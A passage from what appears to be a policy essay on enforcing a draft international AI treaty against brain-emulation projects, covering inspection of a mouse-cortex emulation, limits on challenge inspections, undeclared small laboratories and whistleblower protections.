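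There could still be an innocent reason. Some sections may have been damaged, and the institute may have filled the gap with statistical wiring, as the Fugaku team did for its whole mouse cortex. The inspectors would ask how it chose the missing connections. If the power record also shows two extra weeks of training, they should ask for the data from those weeks. Mouse recordings would suggest an undeclared repair, which breaks the rules but is not very alarming. Computer code or text would be strong evidence that the institute was using the mouse project to develop AI.

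Even if every check went well, the inspectors would know very little about how accurately the emulation reproduced the neurons that nobody recorded. They also could not rule out that the institute's new fitting method was useful for training AI, since an honest project could invent a valuable method. The audit could spread that method, because Article X requires the treaty's technical staff to pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An institute in a third country might reasonably worry about this disclosure.

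### Projects that nobody declares

Inspectors can audit a project only if they know it exists. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large secret efforts with many researchers and AI chips. They concede that smaller efforts, such as developing another kind of machine intelligence, "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". A small group looking for the cortex's learning rule would fit that description, and from outside it would look like an ordinary neuroscience laboratory.

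Article X allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours, but every member of the Executive Council has to agree. The limit is 20 inspections a year in each country, which might be enough for suspected data centres but not for university laboratories, so officials would need a specific reason to choose a particular laboratory.

That reason would most likely come from a colleague. The draft protects people who report violations, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them, and offers asylum to them and their families. But they would have to recognise a violation first, and a doctoral student studying plasticity would struggle to do that because the draft doesn't make clear which discoveries about learning it restricts.
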